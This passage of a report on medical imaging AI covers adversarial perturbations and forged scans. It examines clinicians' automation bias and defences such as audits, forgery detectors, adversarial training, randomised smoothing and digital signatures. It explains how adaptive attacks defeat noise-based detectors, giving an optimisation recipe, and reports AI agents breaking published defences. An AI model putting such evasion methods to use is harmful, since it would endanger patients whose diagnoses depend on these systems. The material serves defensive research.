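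Four of the wrong verdicts were "normal" for patients with cancer. The radiologists failed to order a scan for these patients 2.7% of the time when working alone, and between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time when they saw the wrong verdict. They had recognized nearly all of these cases unaided, so the cases weren't hard. With four X-rays and five radiologists, each session had only 20 readings, so the exact rates are uncertain.

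In the other eight wrong verdicts, the AI called a cancer-free patient abnormal, and the rate of unnecessary scans rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. The radiologists had wanted to scan about half of these patients anyway, so the cases were already borderline.

Radiologists' errors varied somewhat with how the AI's verdict was presented. They ordered more unnecessary scans when they believed the verdict would stay in the patient's file (86.0%) than when they believed it wouldn't (80.5%). Bernstein and colleagues suspect that agreeing with a recorded verdict feels legally safer. Deleting the verdicts would remove that pressure but make it harder to work out later which patients an attack had affected. Radiologists missed fewer cancers when the AI drew a box around each area it called suspicious (20.7%, against 33.0% without boxes). However, the session with boxes always came last,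 so familiarity with the X-rays may explain part of the improvement.

A commercial product's real mistakes had a similar effect on experienced readers. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then again with AI six weeks later. For the 14 cases in which the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Any memory of the first round should have helped them, so it can't explain the drop. Eye tracking also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases when the readers had the AI.

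False alarms did less damage. In the 14 cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers recalled fewer healthy women with the AI than without it, so specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The two systems gave different kinds of advice, which may explain why this seems to contradict the chest X-ray results. The mammography software marked anything with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, so a mark could signal fairly low suspicion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reproduces a normal mammogram with three marks, which had scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them, but an attacker could aim for a high score.

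Even false marks that readers reject take up time. AuntMinnie reports that the median reading time across all cases was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

### How much experience helps

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with the help of suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

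| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the AI was right | Rated correctly when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column, so the difference between the columns reflects more than the harm done by wrong advice. The published abstract gives no score for radiologists working without AI. The comparison between groups is more informative. With wrong advice, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still wrong more than half the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

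Experience made a bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from 30 readings, so the differences between the groups may be smaller than they look. The results also cover only false alarms, and the British screening readers, though experienced, still missed many more cancers when the AI flagged nothing.

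*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance in pathology but led them to follow its wrong suggestions on hard cases. The review also describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

### Other evidence about the patient

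Clinicians who have other evidence don't necessarily use it to correct the AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

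The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. A normal AI model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. For clinicians who also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says these explanations clearly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

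This is discouraging for both kinds of attack. An explanation might have warned the clinician that a perturbation was making the AI respond to the wrong thing. The patient's history and laboratory results may be the only evidence that an image with edited content is false. However, these clinicians weren't radiologists, and probably relied on the AI more than a specialist would.

### Does it help to read the image first?

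A clinician who makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer has at least examined the image without being influenced by that answer. Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) tested this arrangement in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. Participants in an online study chose one of seven diagnoses for a magnified photograph of a skin lesion, then saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis and could change their answer. In the main experiment, with 302 participants, good advice raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%.

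In a further test with 155 participants, the researchers took images that the AI had classified correctly and, without altering the images, rearranged the AI's probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. Unmodified advice improved the participants' accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points, while the rearranged advice reduced it by 6.3 points. Participants in every experience group did worse with the wrong advice.

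The loss of 6.3 points is much smaller than the losses among readers who saw the AI's answer from the start, but reading order is not the only possible explanation. The skin study used different images and participants, and its wrong AI answers were picked at random from six incorrect diagnoses, so they would often have looked implausible. None of these experiments compared the two orders directly.

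Clinicians who read an image before seeing the AI's output may also come to doubt their own reading afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they had changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is a good reason to change. About as many said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. If the AI has been attacked, a clinician who changes her answer because she trusts it more than herself may discard a correct reading.

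Still, reading first has a practical advantage whatever the size of this effect. If the software stores the first diagnosis before it shows the AI's answer, the hospital has a record of every disagreement. A sudden rise in disagreements, or in clinicians abandoning their first answers, would be worth investigating.

### Are an attacker's errors harder to catch?

An attacker can choose cases in which the clinician is unsure. In the skin study, the researchers judged participants' confidence by how quickly they answered. Participants changed 37.5% of the diagnoses they weren't confident about but only 14.7% of those they were confident about. Experts who disagreed with the AI switched 53.9% of the time when unsure and 29.8% when confident. Clinicians are therefore more likely to accept a wrong answer about a borderline mole than an ordinary AI error on a typical mole.

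An attacker may also be able to choose a kind of error that clinicians find plausible and are less likely to correct. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had already marked. These second readers corrected 29 of the 46 errors (63%) where the AI had wrongly marked large calcium deposits, which are usually harmless, but only 9 of the 42 (21%) where it had wrongly marked a benign mass.

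Some attackers have less control than this. The universal pattern for pathology models, for example, causes them to mislabel images as many different tissue types. A pathologist should easily reject a label of fat on an obvious tumour. Such errors might be easier to catch than natural ones, which tend to occur on images that people also find difficult.

But an attack also tends to make the AI very confident, as it did in Finlayson and colleagues' tests. In the skin study, participants were more likely to change their diagnosis when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than it gave theirs. They typically kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's first choice only if the AI ranked it second or third. A strong attack can lower the AI's probability for the correct diagnosis to nearly 0%, and participants were least inclined to keep a diagnosis when its probability was that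 low.

In the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists overruled the AI's false "normal" results in about two-thirds to four-fifths of readings, on cancers they had almost never missed when reading without AI. As a rough guide, clear evidence in the image protects most patients but far from all of them.

These experiments may understate the danger in one respect. The supposed AI was wrong on 12 of 90 chest X-rays and on 12 of the last 40 mammograms, often enough for an alert reader to become wary. Clinicians who had used reliable software for years would probably be less wary during an attack.

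### How much harm gets through

For attacks that fool only the AI, a simple model combines the two steps:

harm = v × a

If half of the altered images fool the AI and the clinician accepts 40% of its wrong answers, 20 of every 100 altered images lead to a wrong decision. An attacker with a copy of the AI can get nearly all of the altered images past it, and the hospital then relies entirely on the clinician to reject the wrong answers.

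Clinicians also make mistakes without AI, so some of that harm would have happened anyway. If b is the error rate of a clinician reading alone, the extra harm caused by the attack is v × (a − b).

How much a clinician's review protects the patient depends on the workflow, and it gives no protection if nobody reads an image after the AI has called it normal. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) simulated such a workflow with 6,904 retinal photographs in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*. Specialists would have read only 7% to 8% of the photographs for diabetic eye disease, because the AI dismissed the rest. Even without an attack, average sensitivity fell from 91.7% to 88.4%. One of the researchers works for VUNO, the company that makes the software.

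The next table applies the model to disease that the AI labels normal and to the rearranged diagnoses in the skin study, assuming that half of the altered images fool the AI.

| Workflow | Clinician's errors alone (b) | Errors after wrong advice (a) | Extra wrong decisions per 100 altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs, diagnosis before advice (Tschandl and colleagues) | – | 6.3 points higher | 3 |
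| Chest X-rays, verdict in view (Bernstein and colleagues) | 2.7% | 20.7% to 33.0% | 9 to 15 |
| Mammograms, AI's marks in view (Taib and colleagues) | 29% | 61% | 16 |
| Same chest X-rays, if nobody read those called normal | 2.7% | 100% | 49 |
| Same mammograms, if nobody read those called normal | 29% | 100% | 36 |

The rows come from different diseases and readers, so small differences between them mean little. The large difference is between workflows in which someone reads the image and those in which nobody does. Even a clinician heavily influenced by the AI prevents more than half of the harm that would occur without a clinician.

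The model counts decisions without weighting them by the harm they can cause. A false "abnormal" on a chest X-ray leads to a CT scan that should clear the patient, whereas cancer treatment may be delayed by months or years after a false "normal". Because most images are normal, the workflows that save the most labour are those in which clinicians skip the images the AI calls normal, which leaves false "normal" answers unchecked.

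### Why it makes sense to trust an accurate AI

These clinicians had some reason to trust AI, so it would be unfair to call them merely careless. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with 69% accuracy alone and 80% with AI. The AI alone scored 81%, so on average the clinicians would have been no less accurate if they had copied its answers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), which tested Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms, the AI detected 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader detected 43.7%. The AI's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2% for the reader.

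Suppose a clinician answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, an AI is correct 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 260 of every 1,000 images. The AI will be right on 180 of these and the clinician on 80. A clinician who always defers to the AI will therefore answer correctly on 100 more of the 1,000 images.

If an attacker alters one image in every 1,000 and the AI is always wrong on it, a clinician who defers to the AI loses less than one correct answer per 1,000 images and still gains about 100. Deferring would lower the clinician's accuracy only if attackers altered more than one image in nine. So a clinician who knows that attacks happen can still be right, on average, to trust the AI.

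An attacker doesn't pick images at random, so the AI's average accuracy doesn't protect a patient whose scan has been altered. A policy of trusting the AI therefore leaves such patients at risk, and hospitals need some other way to protect them. Having clinicians generally distrust the AI isn't the solution, because at any plausible rate of attack that would harm many more patients than it protected.

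Clinicians could trust the AI selectively. The confident experts in the skin study gained nothing from the AI's advice, and Tschandl and colleagues suggest that experts who are sure of a diagnosis should ignore the AI or not consult it. This barely reduces accuracy and would defeat attacks on clear cases, but it wouldn't help with borderline cases, where the expert isn't sure.

How much a clinician should trust the AI could also depend on where the image came from. A radiologist reading scans from her own hospital's scanner has little reason to expect that one in nine is altered. An insurer's reviewer looking at photographs from a clinic already under suspicion might expect that many, and he should probably trust his own reading when it differs from the software's.

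### A second human reader

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. This helps against a perturbation, provided that the second radiologist works independently. If each would miss 29% of a set of cancers and their errors were unrelated, about 8% of the cancers would be missed by both. If both saw that the AI had flagged nothing and each missed 61%, 37% would be missed by both. In practice, radiologists tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so the true figures would be higher.

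The protection is weaker when the second reader sees the first reader's marks. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, the first reader missed a cancer in 52 of 1,760 double readings, and the second reader found it in only 20 of those 52. These figures combine misses by the AI with misses by radiologists.

In the same experiment, however, the second readers were more willing to correct an AI than a colleague. For first readings of equal accuracy, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI, mainly because the second readers rejected its false alarms. They also corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew who or what had made the first reading, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. They had all received the AI's accuracy figures beforehand, and may have been sceptical because they knew it raised many false alarms. Its specificity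 was only 71.5%, against an average of 84.5% for the human first readers. But the second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked.

AI is making fully independent double reading less common. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI's score determined which examinations got a second radiologist, and about 90% were read by only one, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025). An attack that lowered the score of a mammogram with cancer could therefore stop the AI from marking the tumour and also stop the mammogram from going to a second radiologist, who might have found it. A programme could limit this risk by sending some low-scoring mammograms to two radiologists anyway.

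### Random audits and hidden test cases

Where nobody reads the images that the AI classifies as normal, a hospital could have a specialist check some of them. Park and colleagues suggest reviewing the negative results closest to the cut-off, which is a sensible way to find ordinary errors but a poor way to find attacks. A strong perturbation pushes the score far to the wrong side of the cut-off, so the altered image would look like one of the safest to skip. A random sample avoids this problem because the attacker can't influence which images are chosen.

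Suppose a hospital checks a random 5% of the images that its AI calls normal. If an attacker alters one patient's image, there is a 95% chance that nobody checks it, so random audits give a particular patient almost no protection. They work much better against an attacker who alters many images. If someone hides 60 cancers from the AI, and the auditor recognizes 71% of the cancers she checks, there is about an 11% chance that she finds none of them.

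That calculation assumes the auditor is as sensitive as the British readers were without AI. If she could see that the AI had called each image normal, and her sensitivity fell to 39% as theirs did, the chance of finding none would rise to 31%. The audit software should therefore hide the AI's answer until the auditor has given her own.

One missed cancer wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with an image, because every diagnostic AI misses some. The hospital would need to notice that misses had become more common or came from one source. Rereading the images wouldn't reveal erased tumours, so auditors would also have to check some patients' earlier scans or later diagnoses.

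A hospital can measure a, the share of wrong outputs that its clinicians accept, by adding hidden test cases to their work. Each test case would pair an image whose diagnosis is known with a deliberately wrong AI answer, and the software would remove it before it could affect anyone's care. Estimating one clinician's rate would take many test cases. If she accepted 8 wrong answers out of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. If ten clinicians together accepted 80 out of 200, the estimate for the department's average would range from roughly 33% to 47%.

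Hidden test cases might also keep clinicians alert, but clinicians could behave differently if they recognized the tests, as one radiologist in Bernstein and colleagues' study partly did. Too many planted errors could make clinicians distrust good advice, and a hospital would have to weigh that loss of trust against the protection the tests might offer.

The same method could test defences against content edits. The hospital would place an edited scan in the queue and leave the patient's genuine earlier scan in the archive. A radiologist would pass the test if they opened the earlier scan and noticed that the two were inconsistent.

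## Can software detect altered images or resist them?

Software can flag most altered images when they resemble the ones its developers tested it on. It does worse with fakes from an unfamiliar generator, and an attacker who knows how a detector works can often get past it. Developers can also train a diagnostic AI to resist faint noise, but this makes it somewhat less accurate on unaltered images and doesn't protect it against a realistic fake tumour.

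### Exposing a perturbation with random noise

Adding a little random noise to an image rarely changes an AI's answer if the image is genuine, but often does if the image has been perturbed, because many attacks push an image only just past the cut-off between one answer and another. A detector can therefore run the AI on the image it receives, run it again with noise added, and flag the image if the AI's two probabilities differ by more than a set amount.

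Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested a detector of this kind on children's chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain MRI scans in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*. The detector makes eight copies of an image, adds noise with a standard deviation of about 3% of the brightness range, and takes the median result. Its threshold for flagging an image is twice the standard deviation of the changes that noise causes in unaltered images. The researchers attacked three types of network with four methods, including the one-step fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the unaltered ones. Its lowest catch rate was 81.7%, for the one-step attack on retinal photographs.

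These averages leave out attacks that failed to change the diagnosis, which is reasonable because a failed attack does no harm. With the failures included, the detector flagged 86.1% of the attacked chest X-rays for one of the networks. A more serious limitation is that each attack stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped, which a real attacker has no reason to do. The test images were therefore close to the cut-off, where noise can easily restore the original diagnosis.

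The proper test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. The paper treats attempting such an attack as a necessary part of proposing any defence. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report no such attempt, yet their conclusion lists "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among their method's strengths. Earlier in their paper, they write more cautiously that evading the method is as hard as building an attack that survives noise.

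The one-layer mole classifier from the earlier worked example suggests that such attacks can exist. Adding noise of 0.03 to a perturbed photograph leaves the perturbation in place and changes the classifier's score by only about 0.03 × 0.001 × 388 ≈ 0.01, while the perturbation raised it by 3. The classifier would still give the photograph a 73% probability of melanoma, so the detector wouldn't flag it. Noise has a larger effect in a deep network, where the slopes change from one image to the next, so the detector's success depends on the network and the attack.

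### What happened to earlier detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods of detecting perturbations and bypassed all of them. Many of the detectors missed perturbed images even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

Developers then began to test their defences more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The developers had already tried adaptive attacks on nearly all of them, but Tramèr and colleagues still bypassed every one, at least partly.

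One of the thirteen worked much like the radiology detector. Its inventors had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on small everyday photographs, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks tend to leave one of two giveaways. An attack that stops at the cut-off produces an image whose label wavers under noise, while one that pushes as far as it can produces an image on which the network is abnormally confident. They avoided both by looking for an altered image x′ that solves:

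minimise over x′: ‖ z(x′) − z(xₜ) ‖²

Here z(x′) is the network's list of scores for the altered image, xₜ is a genuine image from another class, and the double bars denote the distance between the two images' lists. The altered image gets scores like those of an ordinary member of the wrong class. The detector caught only 17% of these images, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise.

The researchers then averaged the formula over many random draws of noise, much as designers of adversarial patches average over positions. This kept the scores stable when the detector added its own noise. The detector caught none of the new images, and the network misclassified all of them.

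The same method could be simpler to apply to the radiology detector, because its networks have only one score to match. It might need a stronger perturbation, since the radiology tests mostly used changes of less than 3 brightness levels, and a change of 8 levels might be visible in a scan. So the detector could still make an attack harder to hide. But nobody can rule out an adaptive attack without trying one, and the history of similar detectors suggests that a determined attacker would succeed. In medicine, a redesigned version of the pathology pattern has already survived blurring.

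Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers had shown more than thirty published defences to be ineffective by March 2025. *AutoAdvExBench* also tested whether AI agents could break defences on their own when given each defence's paper and code. The best agent broke 21% of the defences from real research projects. Five years earlier, Tramèr and colleagues had written that adaptive attacks couldn't be automated. Models have become far better at programming since early 2025, so 21% is an outdated estimate of what an attacker could automate now.

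### Detectors that learn from perturbed images

Developers can also train a second network to tell clean images from perturbed ones. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, did this for lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Against projected gradient descent attacks with changes of up to 0.004, or about one brightness level, a ResNet detector was 100% accurate on CT and mammograms and 90.0% accurate on MRI. The accuracy may be high partly because the images are medical. A network's features for perturbed medical images are nearly separate from those for clean ones, whereas the two groups overlap for everyday photographs.

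Accuracy fell when the perturbations were smaller. Joel and colleagues point out that smaller perturbations also disrupt the diagnostic AI less. That is true on average, but a small perturbation can still change the diagnosis of a borderline mole.

A trained detector is itself a neural network, so an attacker can use its gradients. Someone with copies of both networks could search for a perturbation that causes the diagnostic AI to give a wrong answer and the detector to label the image "clean". The attacks in this study targeted only the diagnostic AI.

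### Detecting edits and synthetic images

Forgery detectors learn from labelled examples of real and fake images. They rely on traces that people tend to miss, such as unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels or regular patterns in the fine detail.

*Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedForensics, a collection of 116,000 images, half of them fake. Twelve generators made the fakes, which cover ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides, MRI, CT and X-rays. The researchers' detector was 98.9% accurate on ultrasound but 83.4% on X-rays. In a smaller test, a radiologist, a pathologist and a gastroenterologist scored between 68.5% and 74.1%, in line with other reader studies. The detector scored between 89.8% and 95.8%, but it had the advantage of having trained on fakes from the same twelve generators.

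An attacker can choose a generator that the detector's developers have never seen. Three projects from 2026 tested this with edited or synthetic scans:

- Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MedForge*, collected 30,000 genuine chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. They then used ten editing models, including Google's and OpenAI's, to make 30,000 images with an added lesion and 30,000 with a lesion removed.
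- Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CTForensics*, gathered 75,990 CT slices. Their detector trained on fakes from one generator and faced ten in the test.
- Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *HexMIL*, worked with whole CT scans in which only a small region was fake, including a set of 8,577 altered scans. They trained their detector on edits from one generator at a time and tested it on three others.

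| Detector | Generators used in training | Generators absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| MedForensics | 91.6% accuracy | 86.6% (one generator) |
| MedForge | 99.2% accuracy | 93.9% (test mixes four absent and six familiar) |
| CTForensics | 100% accuracy | 95.6% (average of nine) |
| HexMIL | – | AUC 0.92 (average of twelve pairings) |

The MedForensics figure of 86.6% is stronger than it seems, because the unfamiliar images were retinal photographs and the training set contained none. Giving the detector a few labelled examples of the new fakes added 2.1 percentage points.

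The MedForge figure overstates how well the detector handles unfamiliar editing models, because six of the ten models in that test were already familiar to it. If it did as well on those six as before, it caught only about 86% to 88% of the edits from the other four. The share of real images it wrongly flagged also rose, from 0.8% to 7.1%. General-purpose chat models were much weaker. Gemini 3 Pro, given only written hints about what to look for, was 69.2% accurate even when the hints covered every kind of edit.

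The CTForensics average hides weaker results on some generators. The detector made no errors on the 2,000 real slices in its test on the familiar generator, so most of its errors elsewhere were probably missed fakes. Its accuracy on slices from MedSyn, a model that generates CT scans from text, was 80.8%. Half of the slices in that test were real, so the detector probably missed nearly four in ten of the fakes. By the same reasoning, it missed about one in five slices altered with CT-GAN. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged only 58% on the nine unfamiliar generators, where guessing would give 50%.

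The detector nearly always scored fake slices higher than real ones, even for MedSyn, so a lower cut-off would have caught many more fakes. But a hospital can't know the right cut-off for a new generator until it has some of that generator's fakes.

All the real slices in CTForensics came from one collection, and many of the fakes came from models trained on other scans. The detector may have partly learned to recognize that collection. If so, it might flag genuine scans from another hospital as fake.

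Pontorno and colleagues' detector scores small patches of each slice, gives more weight to the patches that seem most informative, and combines the scores into one for the whole scan. Its average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. Its lowest AUC, 0.84, came when it was trained on CT-GAN's edits and tested on a diffusion model's. This weakness matters because CT-GAN dates from 2019 and a forger today would more likely use diffusion.

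A radiologist could check an alarm more easily if the software showed where the edit was. The point that Pontorno and colleagues' detector weighted most heavily fell inside the altered region 70.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues' detector draws a box around the suspicious area before classifying the image, but the boxes overlapped poorly with the edits, averaging 0.31 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The training rewarded boxes for covering the edit and didn't penalize them for being too large.

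The fakes in all these tests came from generators that nobody had tuned against the detector. An attacker could tune a generator this way by training it as in a GAN, with the forgery detector as the discriminator. Chen and colleagues have released their detector publicly and acknowledge that people could use it to make forgeries that are harder to detect.

### Training a diagnostic AI to resist noise

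In adversarial training, the defence that Mądry and colleagues proposed, developers train the diagnostic AI on perturbed images. They look for weights θ that solve:

minimise over θ: E[ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every value in δ between −ε and ε

To find the maximum, the software attacks each training image x, with correct label y, by searching for the perturbation δ that raises the loss L most. It then handles the minimum as in ordinary training, adjusting the weights to lower the loss on those worst cases. The software alternates between the two, so it computes each new attack against the network's latest weights. If each attack takes five steps, training needs roughly six times as much computation as usual.

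*Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this to microscope images of brain tumours from 303 patients. Its loss measures how far apart the network places the features of image tiles from the same slide or patient, without using diagnoses. The attack pushes a tile's features away from those of the patient's other tiles, and the training pulls them back. A simple classifier then assigns one of seven categories by comparing the features with labelled examples.

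The table shows the share of correct answers for 60 test patients, with perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels. Both networks were versions of ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs.

| What the network classified | Ordinary training, unaltered | Ordinary training, perturbed | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tile | 80.1% | 13.1% | 66.5% | 57.0% |
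| Whole slide | 85.6% | 10.5% | 77.4% | 71.2% |
| Patient | 86.7% | 11.7% | 78.3% | 70.0% |

Among 60 patients, adversarial training caused five more errors when nobody had altered the images and prevented 35 when someone had altered all of them. It would therefore raise average accuracy only if attackers targeted more than one patient in eight. A hospital might still want it, because an attacker could single out a patient for whom an error matters a great deal, but other patients would receive more wrong diagnoses. The trained networks also resisted perturbations computed on other networks, which lowered their accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 25 to 30 points for ordinary networks.

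The attack in these tests may not have been very strong, because it took only ten steps and was designed to disturb the network's features instead of directly reversing the diagnosis. For comparison, Malik and colleagues tested a simpler form of adversarial training, which scored 58.3% on unaltered images and 60.1% on perturbed ones. An attack that finds the worst case shouldn't raise accuracy. The difference is about one patient, so it could be chance, but the 70.0% is probably best read as an upper limit.

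Joel and colleagues compared adversarial training with their detector on test sets that were half clean and half perturbed. On MRI, accuracy was 87.9% with adversarial training and 74.1% with detection. On mammograms, detection did better, at 76.4% compared with 66.6%, and on CT the two were almost equal. The detection figures exclude perturbed images that the detector caught, and the AI would have given those patients no diagnosis. Combining the two methods usually gave a result between them. Joel and colleagues conclude that neither method provides universal protection.

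### A guarantee within a radius

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by giving a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading answer has a probability of p₁ on a noisy copy, and the runner-up has a probability of p₂. Then no perturbation shorter than R can change the leading answer:

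R = (σ / 2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

With σ at 0.25 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32

The guarantee works because a perturbation shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the new distribution of copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so only a limited share of the answers can change. In this example, a perturbation of length 0.2 would leave the leading answer with a probability of at least 68%, whatever its pattern. This lower limit falls to 50% at a length of 0.32, beyond which the answer is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

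Finlayson and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 0.02. In a photograph with 150,528 values, changing every value by 0.02 produces a perturbation of length 0.02 × √150,528 ≈ 7.8, about 24 times the guaranteed radius. If the changes are spread evenly over the photograph, the guarantee covers only about 0.0008 per value, or a fifth of one brightness level.

More noise would increase the radius, but it would also hide the disease. Reaching a radius of 7.8 with the same probabilities would require a σ of about 6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That much noise would make diagnosis impossible, so the probabilities would fall and the radius would shrink.

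Within the radius, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same even if it is wrong, such as when the AI calls a melanoma benign. Beyond the radius, the answer may still hold, but this is not guaranteed. The software must also use cautious estimates of the probabilities because it works from a limited number of copies, and classifying hundreds or thousands of copies of each image takes time.

### Why resistance doesn't help against a fake tumour

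Adversarial training and randomised smoothing both assume that the correct answer stays the same when the pixels change, which is true for noise too faint to see. In the training formula, y is the label of the original image, and the network is trained to give the same label to x + δ.

Adding a nodule to an image changes some pixels by far more than ε. A network that still classified the lung as clear would also miss real nodules that look the same. If developers raised ε enough to cover such edits, they would be training the network to miss cancer.

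### What false alarms cost

In a department that takes 1,000 images a day, the radiology noise detector's false-alarm rate of 3.0% would mean about 30 false alarms daily. If each took five minutes to check, staff would spend two and a half hours a day on them. At the 7.1% rate that Chen and colleagues found with unfamiliar generators, there would be 71 false alarms, which would take almost six hours to check. If real attacks are as rare as they seem to be, nearly every alarm would be false, as with human readers.

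False alarms are a bigger problem in CT if the detector judges one slice at a time. A detector that makes no errors on 2,000 real slices could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.15%. At that rate, a genuine scan of 300 slices would have a 36% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Neighbouring slices look alike, so errors would probably cluster in fewer scans, but a hospital would still need to measure the false-alarm rate for whole scans before relying on the software.

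The harm from a false alarm also depends on how staff respond to it. When the software flags a possible perturbation, it could withhold the AI's answer and let a radiologist read the image unaided. Where software reports normal mammograms by itself, a 3% false-alarm rate would send about 30 in every 1,000 of them back to a radiologist, which seems a modest amount of extra work. False alarms could do more harm in a system that moves urgent X-rays up the queue, because a patient with a collapsed lung might lose their place.

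Checking a suspected content edit takes more work, because someone has to find the patient's earlier scans, ask the clinic for its original file or repeat the examination, which for CT means more radiation. An insurer that stopped payments after every alarm would also punish honest clinics. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but more fakes would go undetected. If the scanner had signed the file digitally, staff could check the signature instead of judging the pixels.

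## How can a scan be proved unaltered, and who requires it?

A scanner can add a digital signature to every image it makes, and anyone who later receives the image can use the signature to check whether the data have changed. The check doesn't depend on how the image looks, so it works even when a fake tumour looks real. But it can't detect tampering that happened before the scanner signed the image. The DICOM standard makes signing optional.

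### How a signature exposes a change

A signature starts from a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 zeros and ones. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one pixel by one brightness level flips about half of the digits. The probability that an altered scan gives the original string by chance is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. A perturbation too faint to see therefore changes the hash as much as erasing a tumour does.

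In the *Science* article, Finlayson and colleagues suggested that hospitals store such a "fingerprint" when an image is captured. Investigators could later compare it with the hash of the file that reached the AI. The hospital would have to protect the stored hashes, because an attacker with access to both the image and its hash could alter the image, calculate a new hash and overwrite the old one.

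A digital signature deals with this problem by using a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key freely. For a scan, the process has five steps:

1. The scanner calculates a hash of the pixel data and other important details in the file.
2. It encrypts the hash with its private key. The result is the signature, which it stores in the file along with a certificate that contains the public key and names the key's owner.
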